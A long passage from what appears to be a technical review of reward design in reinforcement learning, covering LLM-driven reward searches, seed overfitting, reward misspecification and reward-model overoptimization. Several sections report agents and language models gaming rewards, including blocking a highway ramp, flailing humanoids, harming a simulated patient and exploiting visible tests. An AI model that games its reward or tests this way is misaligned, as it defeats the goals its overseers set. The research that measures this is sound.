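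These results alone were not enough to predict whether the reward or the settings would matter more in the next environment, which favours searching over both. The joint search needed only a modest amount of compute. With SAC, it usually matched the best separate search after about a third of its budget. The whole budget for SAC was equivalent to 80 full training runs, which took about 60 hours for Humanoid. Designers who rely on refitting rewards for each new learner would need roughly that much compute each time, even in a fast simulator with a task metric that a program can compute.

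### Benchmark rewards that favour an algorithm

Benchmarks usually use the same reward for every algorithm to make the comparison fair. But if that reward works better with some algorithms than others, it gives those algorithms an advantage, as in the table with learners A and B.

Several standard walking tasks, for example, give an agent a survival bonus for every step it doesn't fall over, 1 for most robots and 5 for Humanoid. In *Simple Random Search Provides a Competitive Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained simple policies by changing their parameters at random and moving towards the changes that raised the return. With the bonus included, this method often found policies that stood still for the whole episode, which earns Humanoid 5,000 over 1,000 steps. They removed the bonus during training but kept it for the final evaluation, and random search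 then competed well with far more complicated algorithms. If they had left the bonus in, they might have concluded that random search can't learn to walk.

Algorithms can also rank differently on two versions of a benchmark task that share a name. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should hop forward without falling. In the version from OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of tasks, each step gives a bonus for staying upright plus a reward for speed, and a fall ends the episode. In the DeepMind Control version, each step gives between 0 and 1 for moving fast while upright, and the episode continues after a fall. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compares four algorithms on both versions: SAC, two methods that learn a model of the environment (MBPO and ALM), and one that learns skills without a reward (DIAYN). All four were first presented with the Gym version. The paper finds that the choice of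 version can drastically change which algorithms look good.

This comparison is more a reason for caution about benchmarks than a test of rewards, because the two Hopper tasks differ in when an episode ends as well as in what they reward, and either difference could change the ranking. Ending an episode when the Hopper falls also changes the data the learner collects, which no longer include hundreds of steps spent lying on the ground.

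Two papers from 2026 ranked PPO and its off-policy rivals in opposite orders. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid to copy 13 recorded movements, such as walking, squatting and hopping, with a reward at each step for how closely it matched the recording. Each algorithm had 65 training runs. PPO reached a return of about 1,530, SAC about 1,260 and TD3 about 1,080, and the researchers give this as one reason for making PPO the default in their software.

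In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations*, Wang, Bianco and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated sprinter with 136 muscles. The reward was forward speed plus a fixed bonus for staying in the race, minus a penalty for "pain" when a joint bent past its limits. Policies trained with the off-policy algorithms TD3 and SAC covered about 100 metres in ten seconds, while PPO's covered about 60 and had shorter strides. PPO also needed 36 to 48 hours of training, compared with about 12 for the other two.

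In both cases, the researchers' favoured algorithm did best on the reward they used with it. The motion-copying reward belongs to a method that *LocoMuJoCo* pairs with PPO, and Wang and colleagues built their system around FastTD3. The results could arise because each reward suits the algorithm it was paired with, but several other differences could also explain them. Al-Hafez and colleagues used one settings file for all three algorithms, which may have suited PPO, whereas Wang and colleagues used versions of TD3 and SAC adapted to large parallel simulations. Copying a recorded movement also provides detailed guidance at every step, while the sprinter has to discover how to run. One paper measured the return on the training reward, and the other measured the distance covered.

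Each paper tests only one reward with different algorithms, and the tasks differ between papers, so their results cannot be combined to calculate an interaction between reward and algorithm. Separating the effect of the reward would require a second reward for the same task. For the sprinter, a designer could put as much effort into choosing the pain penalty and the bonus with PPO as Wang and colleagues did with FastTD3, then train both algorithms on both rewards and compare the distances. If PPO still covered only 60 metres with its own reward, the original reward would not be the cause.

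## How much of a tuned reward is fitted to chance

A reward can appear to suit PPO better than SAC just because it had a lucky run with PPO. Suppose eight rewards each give policies that score 0.5 on average with PPO, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between training runs. A designer trains each reward once with PPO and keeps the top scorer. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 0.78, which is 0.28 above its true average. If the designer then switches to SAC, and SAC also averages 0.5 with this reward, the change of algorithm will seem to have lowered the score by about 0.28, but retraining with PPO on a new seed would produce the same drop on average.

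Training each reward on three seeds reduces the standard deviation of its average score to 0.2/√3, or 0.12, and the winner's false advantage to about 0.16. Trying more rewards increases the false advantage. With one run each, the best of 80 equally good rewards looks 0.49 better than it is. A plot of the best score so far therefore keeps rising during a search even if the search never finds a better reward.

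Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Suppose the rewards' true averages also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The winner's lead over the average candidate then splits as follows (figures rounded).

| Search | Apparent lead | Genuine | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 rewards, one run each | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 8 rewards, three runs each | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
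| 24 rewards, one run each | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The last two searches both use 24 runs. The one that tries 24 rewards once each finds the slightly better reward, although half of that reward's lead is luck. Running each reward only once can therefore be sensible, if the designer retrains the winner on new seeds and reports only the new score.

### From tuning seeds to test seeds

Researchers first documented this problem in comparisons of algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) trained one algorithm with the same settings on ten random seeds and split the runs into two groups of five. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) showed that settings can overfit to the seeds used for tuning, and recommended tuning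 on one set of seeds and testing on another.

Recent reward searches partly follow this advice. They typically train each candidate once, then retrain the winner several times, most often on five seeds. Five runs can still leave a lot of uncertainty. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 11.75 and a standard deviation of 9.69 for a simulated robot hand reward retrained on five seeds. The standard error of that average is about 4.3. Some of the runs probably learned the task well while others barely learned it, so a single run during the search could have made the same reward look excellent or useless.

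### A search with three sets of seeds

In a November 2026 paper, Metoyer measured how much of a search's result carries over to new seeds, and registered the tests publicly before the search began. The tasks were gridworlds in which an agent must use keys, open doors or pick up objects. Each candidate reward added bonuses for seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or opening a box. The bonuses work like appetites. An event relieves a need, the agent receives the reduction in need as reward, and the need may then grow back. For each of the four kinds of event, three numbers set the event's weight, how much relief it brings and how fast the need returns.

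Two searches each tried 120 candidate reward functions. One drew them at random, and the other used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws ten candidates at a time and shifts its sampling towards the best scorers. PPO trained agents on every candidate in two tasks, with three seeds per task, and the score was the average success rate over the whole of training. Metoyer then retrained the top three candidates from each search on ten fresh seeds per task. The searches took 1,440 of the 1,560 runs.

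| Finalist | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, first | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES, second | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES, third | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random, first | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random, second | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random, third | 0.510 | 0.619 |

In the search, every CMA-ES finalist beat every random-search finalist. On fresh seeds, the order reversed completely. The CMA-ES scores could have fallen because those finalists were selected partly for luck, but then the random-search scores should have fallen too, since those finalists were also the best of 120. Metoyer suggests that the choice of seeds may have mattered. The two searches used different seeds at both stages, and the ten candidates in a batch shared theirs, so an easy set could raise the scores of the whole batch. Two of the CMA-ES finalists came from the same batch. Metoyer didn't test either explanation.

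To help settle which search did better, Metoyer took the finalist with the best fresh-seed score from each search and trained it on 20 more seeds per task. Averaged over the two tasks, the CMA-ES choice scored 0.593 and the random-search choice 0.581. The CMA-ES choice's lead had shrunk from 0.08 in the search to 0.012.

Metoyer tentatively attributes the tie to success depending mainly on four yes-or-no choices. A good reward function rewarded both pickups and door events, and didn't let the need for either grow back. One random candidate in 16 gets all four choices right, so a random search of 120 candidates should include seven or eight that do.

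A designer can also draw the wrong general lessons from the record of a search. Across all 240 candidates, rewards that gave a bonus for dropping objects scored higher than rewards that penalized it, 0.296 against 0.201. Among the random candidates alone, those with the bonus scored lower, 0.105 against 0.171. One possible reason is that CMA-ES kept sampling near its early high scorers, so any feature they happened to share appeared in many later high scorers.

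### An unseen task and an unseen action

Metoyer also tested the reward chosen by CMA-ES on a task that neither search had used, in which the agent had to open a side room, take a key from it and unlock another door. The average success rate over training was 0.457 with this reward, 0.298 with the one chosen by random search, 0.064 with only a bonus for new views, and 0.004 with only the task reward. The differences are large and each result comes from 20 seeds, so some of the benefit of the CMA-ES reward clearly carries over to a new task.

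The searched reward was still weak for that task. Only 4 of the 20 agents trained with it solved the task reliably by the end of training, whereas all 20 did with a reward that Metoyer had wired by hand to recognize the key and the locked door. Metoyer's untested explanation is that an agent may use up the searched reward's door bonus on an unlocked door, because only the first door event in each episode earns it. At least some of the hand-wired reward's success came from Metoyer's knowledge of which events mattered. In a training task where it rewarded any pickup or door event, it scored 0.073, far below the searched reward's 0.349.

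In the last test, Metoyer gave agents an extra action that set every need to zero, which gave the agent all the remaining bonuses at once. In one of the original training tasks, adding this reset cut the searched reward's score from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents reached with the task reward alone. Solving the task was still worthwhile, because an agent could use the reset once and then go for the key, but the bonuses no longer drew agents towards keys and doors. Late in training, agents still acted fairly randomly and used the reset on 8% of steps, compared with the 14% expected from purely random choices.

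With 20 seeds in each condition, a drop that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. The search compared rewards only in worlds without a reset, so it could not select for rewards that work in worlds with one.

### How Eureka searches for a reward

Most recent searches use a language model to write the candidates. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known method, and it runs the same loop as the earlier example of the robot arm pressing a button. In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions from a description of the task and the environment's source code, with any existing reward removed. PPO trains a policy on each, and GPT-4 then revises the best reward function using its training statistics.

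For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, generating 400 candidate rewards. They then trained PPO on each final reward five more times. Eureka's rewards beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of the 29 simulated robot tasks.

The learning algorithm stays the same throughout. Ma and colleagues say they show GPT-4 how training went partly because a reward's success depends on the algorithm and its settings. This feedback fits the reward to PPO by design. If PPO makes no progress on one component, GPT-4 may rewrite or remove it, even though another algorithm might have learned from it.

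The comparison with human experts also used only one learner, PPO. Earlier researchers had tuned its settings to make the human-written rewards work, which gives those rewards an advantage. Eureka's rewards also had an advantage, because its search tested hundreds of candidates with the same settings. The result is good evidence that Eureka finds strong rewards for PPO with those settings, but it doesn't show which set of rewards would work better with SAC.

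Later methods changed how the search proposes and evaluates rewards but kept the learner fixed. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges candidates in a tree so that the search can return to older ideas. MLREF builds rewards from a library of reusable components. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that watches videos of the trained policy, and explicitly assumes that the learning procedure is fixed. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) introduces LEARN-Opt, in which a language model also writes the measures used to evaluate the policies.

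| Method | Learner in the search | Learner in the final test | Seeds in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | PPO | PPO | 5 |
| RF-Agent | PPO | PPO | 5 |
| MLREF | PPO, 3,000 epochs | PPO, 20,000 epochs | 5 |
| Reward Design Agent | SAC | SAC | 3 |
| LEARN-Opt | A2C | A2C | the search seed and 4 new ones |
| Metoyer's search | PPO | PPO | 20 |

When Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method in MLREF, the search often chose rewards that scored well during the search but poorly in the final test. They took this as a sign of overfitting. The result is hard to interpret because the final test used longer training as well as new seeds. The rewards could have been lucky during the search, or they could have suited only short runs.

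### One seed for the search, four for the test

LEARN-Opt measures fit to a seed more directly. Cardenoso and Caarls used one fixed seed for all training during the search and repeated the search ten times for each of five tasks. They then trained each final reward once more on the search seed and once on each of four new seeds. In one version, they supplied the task metric instead of letting the language model invent its own. The averages over ten searches for four of the tasks were as follows.

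| Task and measure | Original reward, new seeds | Found reward, search seed | Found reward, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 8.12 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 5.33 | 4.53 |
| Opening a drawer, share of steps | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

On the search seed, the rewards found by the search beat the simulator's original reward on average in every task except Humanoid, but on new seeds they did so in none of the five tasks. For Ant, an apparent improvement of 15% disappeared.

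Some of that difference may be due to the search seed. The original rewards were scored only on the new seeds, so if the search seed was easy, the found rewards had an advantage that the originals didn't. Eureka's rewards, which Cardenoso and Caarls found using the same search seed, did slightly better on the new seeds in Ant (5.55 against 5.28). That difference is tiny compared with the variation between searches, but it suggests that rewards don't automatically score well on the search seed.

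Which search a designer happened to run mattered even more. When the language model invented its own measures, the Ant rewards from ten searches averaged 5.30 on new seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.50. The best reached 8.07, so a designer who ran all ten could have improved on the original reward, but a single search would most likely have produced a worse one. Giving the model the task metric cut the standard deviation to 0.41.

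Cardenoso and Caarls recommend running several searches and keeping the best result. However, they chose the best of the ten rewards by its score on the four new seeds, so those seeds were part of the selection. An unbiased score for the winner would need another set of seeds. The correction for Ant would probably be small, because scores varied far more between the ten rewards than between the winner's runs.

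They also separate two goals that need different tests. Someone who needs only one working policy can keep the one from the lucky run, since it did learn well, and the reward's results on other seeds don't matter. But anyone who wants to publish the reward, or to train again after changing the robot, needs its score on new seeds.

### Six methods and thirty design choices

If searches vary this much, a single search per method is weak evidence of which method is better. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark that runs the methods as different configurations of one program. The paper compared six published methods on 21 tasks, with five or ten independent searches for each method on each task. Within each set of tasks, every method used the same learner.

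The differences between methods were mostly small. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards instead of only the best one, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest by more than the margin of error.

The researchers also switched 30 design choices on and off in nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- showing the language model the last four turns of the search;
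- giving it feedback in summarized form;
- ranking rewards by task success;
- evaluating the policy from the point in training where it earned the most of its own reward.

With 95% intervals, about one of 30 useless choices would look helpful by chance, so most of these four effects are probably real. But many ideas that had seemed useful in the papers that proposed them made no clear difference here, and neither did several of the benchmark team's own ideas.

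The team then built a new search method by trying 24 configurations on four tasks, stopping when one beat its starting point by 0.21. They were again selecting on noisy scores, this time among search methods. The winner still ranked above the published methods on tasks not used to develop it, as did a variant that used the benchmark's own reward to choose between candidates. So the advantage wasn't just luck on the four development tasks.

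Another experiment tested how much Eureka gains from its rounds of feedback by having it generate 16 candidate rewards either all at once or over several rounds. The number of rounds made little difference in seven of ten robot-arm tasks, but a single round did worst in the other three, which were harder. So feedback helps on some hard tasks, but on the others Eureka does about as well by generating many rewards at once and keeping the best.

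Further rounds also didn't bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's own. Over five rounds on the robot-arm tasks, the EPIC distance between the two sets of rewards fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. Rewards that were closer to the benchmark's didn't produce better policies either. One would expect this if the search were adapting rewards to PPO, but also if many different rewards work well.

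### High scores for strange behaviour

The benchmark's humanoid tasks have a fault that repeated runs cannot reveal. Two members of the team rated videos of 67 policies trained to walk or crawl. Nine earned more than 75% of the return that counts as success under the benchmark's own reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, with the robots flailing their way forward. To check whether the scoring was at fault, the researchers handwrote policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned comparable returns.

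The study had only two raters, and both had a stake in the result because they belonged to the team that ran it, but the evidence from the hand-written policies doesn't depend on their opinion. The benchmark rewards the wrong thing, so training on a thousand seeds would only measure the wrong thing more precisely. In another task, a robot arm meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well while pressing on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

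Replacing the metric with a model that scores videos introduces a different kind of error. The team's video judge was off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 for high-scoring policies, nearly double its error on the others. Averaging over seeds removes errors that vary at random from run to run, but if the judge is consistently wrong about something the camera doesn't show, such as contact force, the search will keep selecting for that error.

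### Trying a searched reward with another algorithm

Because the learner was fixed, an obvious next test is to train a different algorithm on a reward found with PPO. There appears to be no published test of this kind for Eureka's rewards or those of the later methods in the table above.

The nearest case is *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2024). Their language model writes two pieces of code. One calculates extra information for the agent, such as its distance from a target, and the other turns this into a bonus added to the task reward. They searched for this code using TD3, reused it with PPO and SAC, and found that it still helped. This is encouraging, but the agents received the extra information together with the bonus, and either could have produced the gain. The result also doesn't show whether a search with PPO would have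 found better code for PPO.

Rewards learned by gradient descent are a looser comparison. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) reports that a reward learned while training actor-critic agents was also useful to Q-learning agents. Results were more mixed in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which infers rewards from demonstrations and reuses them in altered environments. Rewards inferred with PPO worked well for SAC, while rewards inferred with SAC did poorly even when SAC reused them. In that experiment, which algorithm inferred the reward mattered more than whether the same algorithm later used it.

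### What more seeds can settle

When a reward found with PPO does worse with SAC, the fall has two parts:

search score with PPO − new score with SAC = (search score with PPO − new score with PPO) + (new score with PPO − new score with SAC)

The first bracket is the part due to luck in the search. It shrinks towards zero as the designer trains each candidate on more seeds, and the designer can measure it directly by retraining the winner. For Metoyer's CMA-ES choice it was about 0.10, the difference between 0.692 in the search and 0.593 in the final evaluation. Using more seeds gives a more precise measurement of the second bracket but doesn't shrink it.

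Like any test for overfitting, this one needs a second reward, ideally from an equally large search with SAC, and new runs of both algorithms on both rewards. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs and each of the four averages uses n seeds, the interaction between reward and algorithm has a standard error of 2 × 0.2/√n. With the usual five seeds, the standard error is 0.18, so an interaction would have to be around 0.35 to be distinguishable from chance. With 20 seeds, an interaction of 0.18 would be enough.

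Such a test would separate luck from fit to an algorithm, but it would not detect the flailing humanoids or the reset action, because every new run would use the same faulty metric and the same set of actions as the search. Finding those faults requires a different measure of success or a changed environment, which someone has to think of first.

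## What happens when the learner trains longer or grows more capable

A stronger learner can find such faults even if nobody anticipated them. Suppose a designer tunes a shaped reward with a small network and a short run, then uses the same reward to train a larger network for ten times as long. The new learner should need the shaping less if it only made up for the old learner's limits, but if tuning hid an error that the old learner was too weak to find, the new one should find it and do worse at the task. Invented scores show how the two cases differ.

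| Reward | Weak learner | Strong learner |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 20 | 90 |
| Shaping that makes up for limits | 80 | 90 |
| Shaping with a hidden error | 80 | 10 |

A designer who tunes with the weak learner sees 80 in both cases. Both predictions can also hold for the same reward function. In the corridor, the far-sighted walker is the learner that doesn't need the rewards for A and B but gets stuck collecting them.

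### Four simulated tasks and nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran the first systematic test of the second prediction. They wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards, or proxies, for four simulated tasks, trained agents on each, and measured the true reward separately.

| Task | The agent controls | One of the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | self-driving cars among human drivers | average speed in place of commute time |
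| Epidemic | social distancing rules | leaves out political cost |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | a plane | gives too little weight to smooth movement |
| Diabetes | insulin doses | health risk in place of treatment cost |

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) varied the learner's capability in four ways: the size of its networks, the length of training, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations. It tested network size most fully, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. As the networks grew, true reward fell under five of the nine proxy rewards, and under four of those it fell suddenly.

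One sudden fall came in a task where cars join a highway from a ramp and the proxy reward is average speed. Small networks merged, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger ones stopped the self-driving car on the ramp, which kept the highway moving but left the car's passengers stuck. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting. If it merges and all 21 then drive at 18 metres per second, the average speed is 18. If it stays put, 20 cars drive at 20 and one at 0, so the average is about 19 and the proxy reward is higher. Of the 23 policies that the researchers could clearly label for this proxy, 7 were problematic.

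The other three measures of capability gave weaker evidence. In Riverraid, longer training raised both the proxy and true rewards at first, then lowered the true reward. More precise actions in traffic and more testing for infection in the epidemic lowered the true reward, while the proxy stayed about the same. The traffic and epidemic agents were not getting better at collecting the proxy reward, so the second prediction doesn't explain why their true reward fell.

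The merging case is also unusual because its proxy, average speed, was negatively correlated with the true reward. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues checked, the correlation was positive, and the true reward could still fall. Because the researchers built the flaws in on purpose, five in nine is not an estimate of how often a tuned reward hides an error.

Whether a result counts as a failure can depend on who is judging. In the diabetes task, larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for a hospital visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves enough to pay for about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more overall, but a patient who cares only about health would prefer it.

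### When stronger models do better

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines the extreme case of the second prediction, an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximizes a fixed reward for outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, this agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and an agent with the right limit on its capability produces good outcomes. The theorem doesn't show how close today's learners are to that limit.

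Reward hacking means collecting reward without doing the task as intended. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found it only in language models above a certain size in its test environment. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found more of it in reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning than in other language models.

*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in long coding tasks. Nearly all models passed the tests they could see, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between visible and hidden results was smaller for more capable models, though it never reached zero.

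A difference between the rewards may explain part of this. A correct program passes the visible tests, so a strong model can get a full score by doing the task properly. In the merging task, doing the task properly earns less than blocking the ramp, so greater skill doesn't make the reward match the intended goal. *SpecBench* also compared finished models, whose general abilities differ in many ways, whereas Pan and colleagues trained each network on the flawed reward.

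### The overoptimization curve

A reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, makes errors that nobody intended. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model trains against one. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimized the language model against a proxy and tracked its gold score.

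The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers measured how far a policy had moved by the KL divergence, which compares its output probabilities with those of the starting model. With d for the square root of that divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. In the second, it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

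Random noise in the proxy can't produce this fall by itself. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, selecting answers more heavily by the proxy still raises the gold score, but only half as much as the proxy score. The gold score falls only if errors become more common, or larger, in the answers that the proxy scores highly.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not make the problem worse. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence from their starting points, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. This need not contradict the traffic results, because it compares policies that have moved equally far. A larger policy could still do more damage if its training took it further. A penalty on divergence worked like stopping early, in that it limited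 how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance.

### Recent measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Smaller models in that study relied more on simple features such as length, so a weak learner can also exploit a reward's crudest errors.

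*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the pattern with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, an 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600. Over the same period, its proxy score rose from about 60% to 72%. Someone who tuned the rubric in 240-step runs would have missed the decline in the gold score.

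In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model got 50% of 84 held-out questions right at step 15 of training and 33% at step 45, while its proxy reward rose. By the end of training, its answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points. Any early improvement must have ended within the first few steps.

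The curve doesn't always turn down. *MEND* (2026) trained an image generator on several reward models for 200 updates:

- With a predictor of how attractive people find an image, the trained score rose from 5.2 to 9.7 and every other measure collapsed.
- With a model of human preferences called HPSv2.1, the trained score kept rising between updates 100 and 200 while its successor, HPSv3, which played no part in training, gave falling scores.
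- With another preference model, PickScore, HPSv3 rose from 2.93 at update 50 to 3.31 at update 150, then levelled off at 3.34.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) attributes such differences to whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that training moves towards. For example, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score is wrong everywhere but ranks all answers correctly, so selecting by it can't lower the true score.

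Better data postpones the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how the achievable improvement depends on the number of preference comparisons M and the allowed divergence K. It grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more improvement and risks overoptimization. Doubling the data therefore adds only about 0.7 to the useful divergence. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score followed this slow growth closely. If the improvement were proportional to √log M, that 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%. The experiments used selection or reweighting of sampled answers instead of training a policy, so they don't measure any additional effects of reinforcement learning.

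Designers can also retrain the reward model on the new policy's answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization shrank with each round of retraining, with little further improvement after about three rounds. This changes the reward along with the learner, as supporters of fitted rewards recommend.

### Harder mistakes to catch

A reward can also get worse without changing, because a stronger learner makes different mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with verifiers, language models that judged whether a proposed solution was right without seeing a reference answer. On mathematics problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

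The researchers attribute the difference to the kind of mistake each model makes. Weak models contradict themselves or make visible slips, while strong models tend to miss a case early and then reason consistently to a wrong answer. A separate model that looked for surface errors found fewer in stronger models' work. The verifier and the stronger generator both belong to the Qwen family and may share weaknesses, but the decline appeared with nearly all of the 15 verifiers tested.

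This would give a learner a much weaker signal. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions from both models. A correct solution from the weak model is then 63 percentage points more likely than a wrong one to earn a reward (95% against 32%). For the strong model, the difference is 12 points (95% against 83%).

Zhou and colleagues compared finished models, so their result doesn't show that a single model goes through the same decline as it trains. Gupta and Joshi (2026) make this point in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, and note that nobody has directly measured how training changes the rate of exploitable errors. They also find that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors a policy can learn to trigger can stop its progress or ruin it. A policy too weak to trigger these errors is safe from them until it improves.

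### How shaping saves samples

Theory supports the first prediction, that a stronger learner needs less help. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) studies an algorithm that gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. Without guidance, the algorithm has to explore nearly every state. With guidance, it receives a rough guess Ṽ of V*, the best return available from each state, and a factor β large enough that V* never exceeds βṼ. It uses the guess to scale its bonuses and cap its own estimates.

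The cap lets the algorithm rule out an action in state s if the action's immediate reward plus β times the average guess for the next state is below V*(s), because that action can't be the best choice. Suppose the best return from a junction is 0.8, and turning left gives no immediate reward and leads to a state with a guess of 0.3. With β = 1.5, turning left is worth at most 0.45, so the algorithm soon stops turning left and never explores the rooms reachable only that way. With β = 3, the limit is 0.9, so it has to keep exploring them.

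The main term in the bound on lost reward grows with the square root of the product of the number of states left to explore and the number of episodes. Halving the number of those states therefore halves the number of episodes needed to reach the same average loss per episode. In the simulations, guidance helped most when the agent started between two corridors and could ignore one of them. It helped much less in a single corridor, where all exploration led the same way.

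On this account, shaping reduces the number of samples a learner needs, so one that can train longer can do without it. The bonuses fade as the agent gathers data, so they don't change what it finally learns. The cap is safe only if β is large enough, since a cap below the true value could rule out the best action. Gupta and colleagues also made their guesses by randomly rescaling the true best returns, which a designer wouldn't know.

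### Fading the guidance out

If help is needed only for a while, a designer can withdraw it during training. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called HuRL, which starts from a guess h(s) of each state's long-term value. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner collects experience in the original environment.
2. The method picks a mixing number λ between 0 and 1, usually higher than in the previous round.
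3. It replaces each reward r with r + (1 − λ)γh(s′), where s′ is the next state, and lowers the discount factor from γ to λγ.
4. The learner trains on the altered rewards.

At λ = 0, the learner looks one step ahead and relies on the guess for everything after that. At λ = 1, the learner faces the original task without the guess.

In the corridor at γ = 0.99, suppose the designer guesses values of 3 for the start, 5 for A, 8 for B and 0 for both end states. Even at λ = 0, entering A is worth 4.95 and taking the exit is worth 1, so the walker heads for the goal. With a poor guess of 0.5 for all three cells, entering A is worth only about 0.5, so the walker takes the exit. Once λ passes about 0.23, the goal's real reward counts enough that the walker heads for the goal despite the poor guess.

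Cheng and colleagues divide a policy's total loss into regret, which comes from solving the altered problem badly, and bias, which comes from having altered the problem. A low λ makes the problem easier to learn but can add bias, while λ = 1 removes the bias but leaves the task at its full difficulty.

HuRL sped up SAC's learning on most of five simulated robot tasks, each run with 30 seeds. But on the one-legged Hopper, the best schedule hardly faded the guidance. It kept λ near 0.95, and values above 0.98 did worse. If γ was 0.99, a λ of 0.95 shortens the learner's effective horizon from 100 steps to about 17. So SAC still benefited from the guidance when training ended. The researchers also had to tune the schedule for each task and each guess, which gives a designer more settings to revisit when the learner changes.

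### Telling a slow reward from a wrong one

When a new learner does badly at the task with an old reward, the designer can compare its return under that reward with the return of a policy known to be good at the task. If the learner's policy earns more, the reward is invalid. This is the case with the shuttling walker, so more training will not help it. If the good policy earns more, the learner has failed to find behaviour that the reward favours, and more training or better exploration might find it. The reward may still be invalid, because a stronger learner might find a bad policy that earns even more.

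| Evidence | Can it separate the two? |
|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, larger networks | Yes, where proxy reward rose as true reward fell |
| Pan and colleagues, finer actions and better observations | No, because proxy reward hardly changed |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes, with the gold model as the standard |
| Zhou and colleagues | No, because nothing was trained on the verdicts |
| Gupta and colleagues, mazes | Yes, because the best policy is known |
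| Cheng and colleagues, potential-based shaping | Yes, because the theorem guarantees validity |

The last row is the clearest example of a valid but slow reward. Cheng and colleagues gave SAC a potential-based reward built from the same guess, as a comparison for HuRL. SAC did worse with it than with no shaping at all. They suggest this happened because the shaping changed the size of the rewards, to which SAC is sensitive, and because SAC kept its long horizon even though the guess would have let it plan over a shorter one. Metoyer's reset action probably belongs with the slow cases too, since it kept the task worth solving but removed the incentive to move towards keys and doors.

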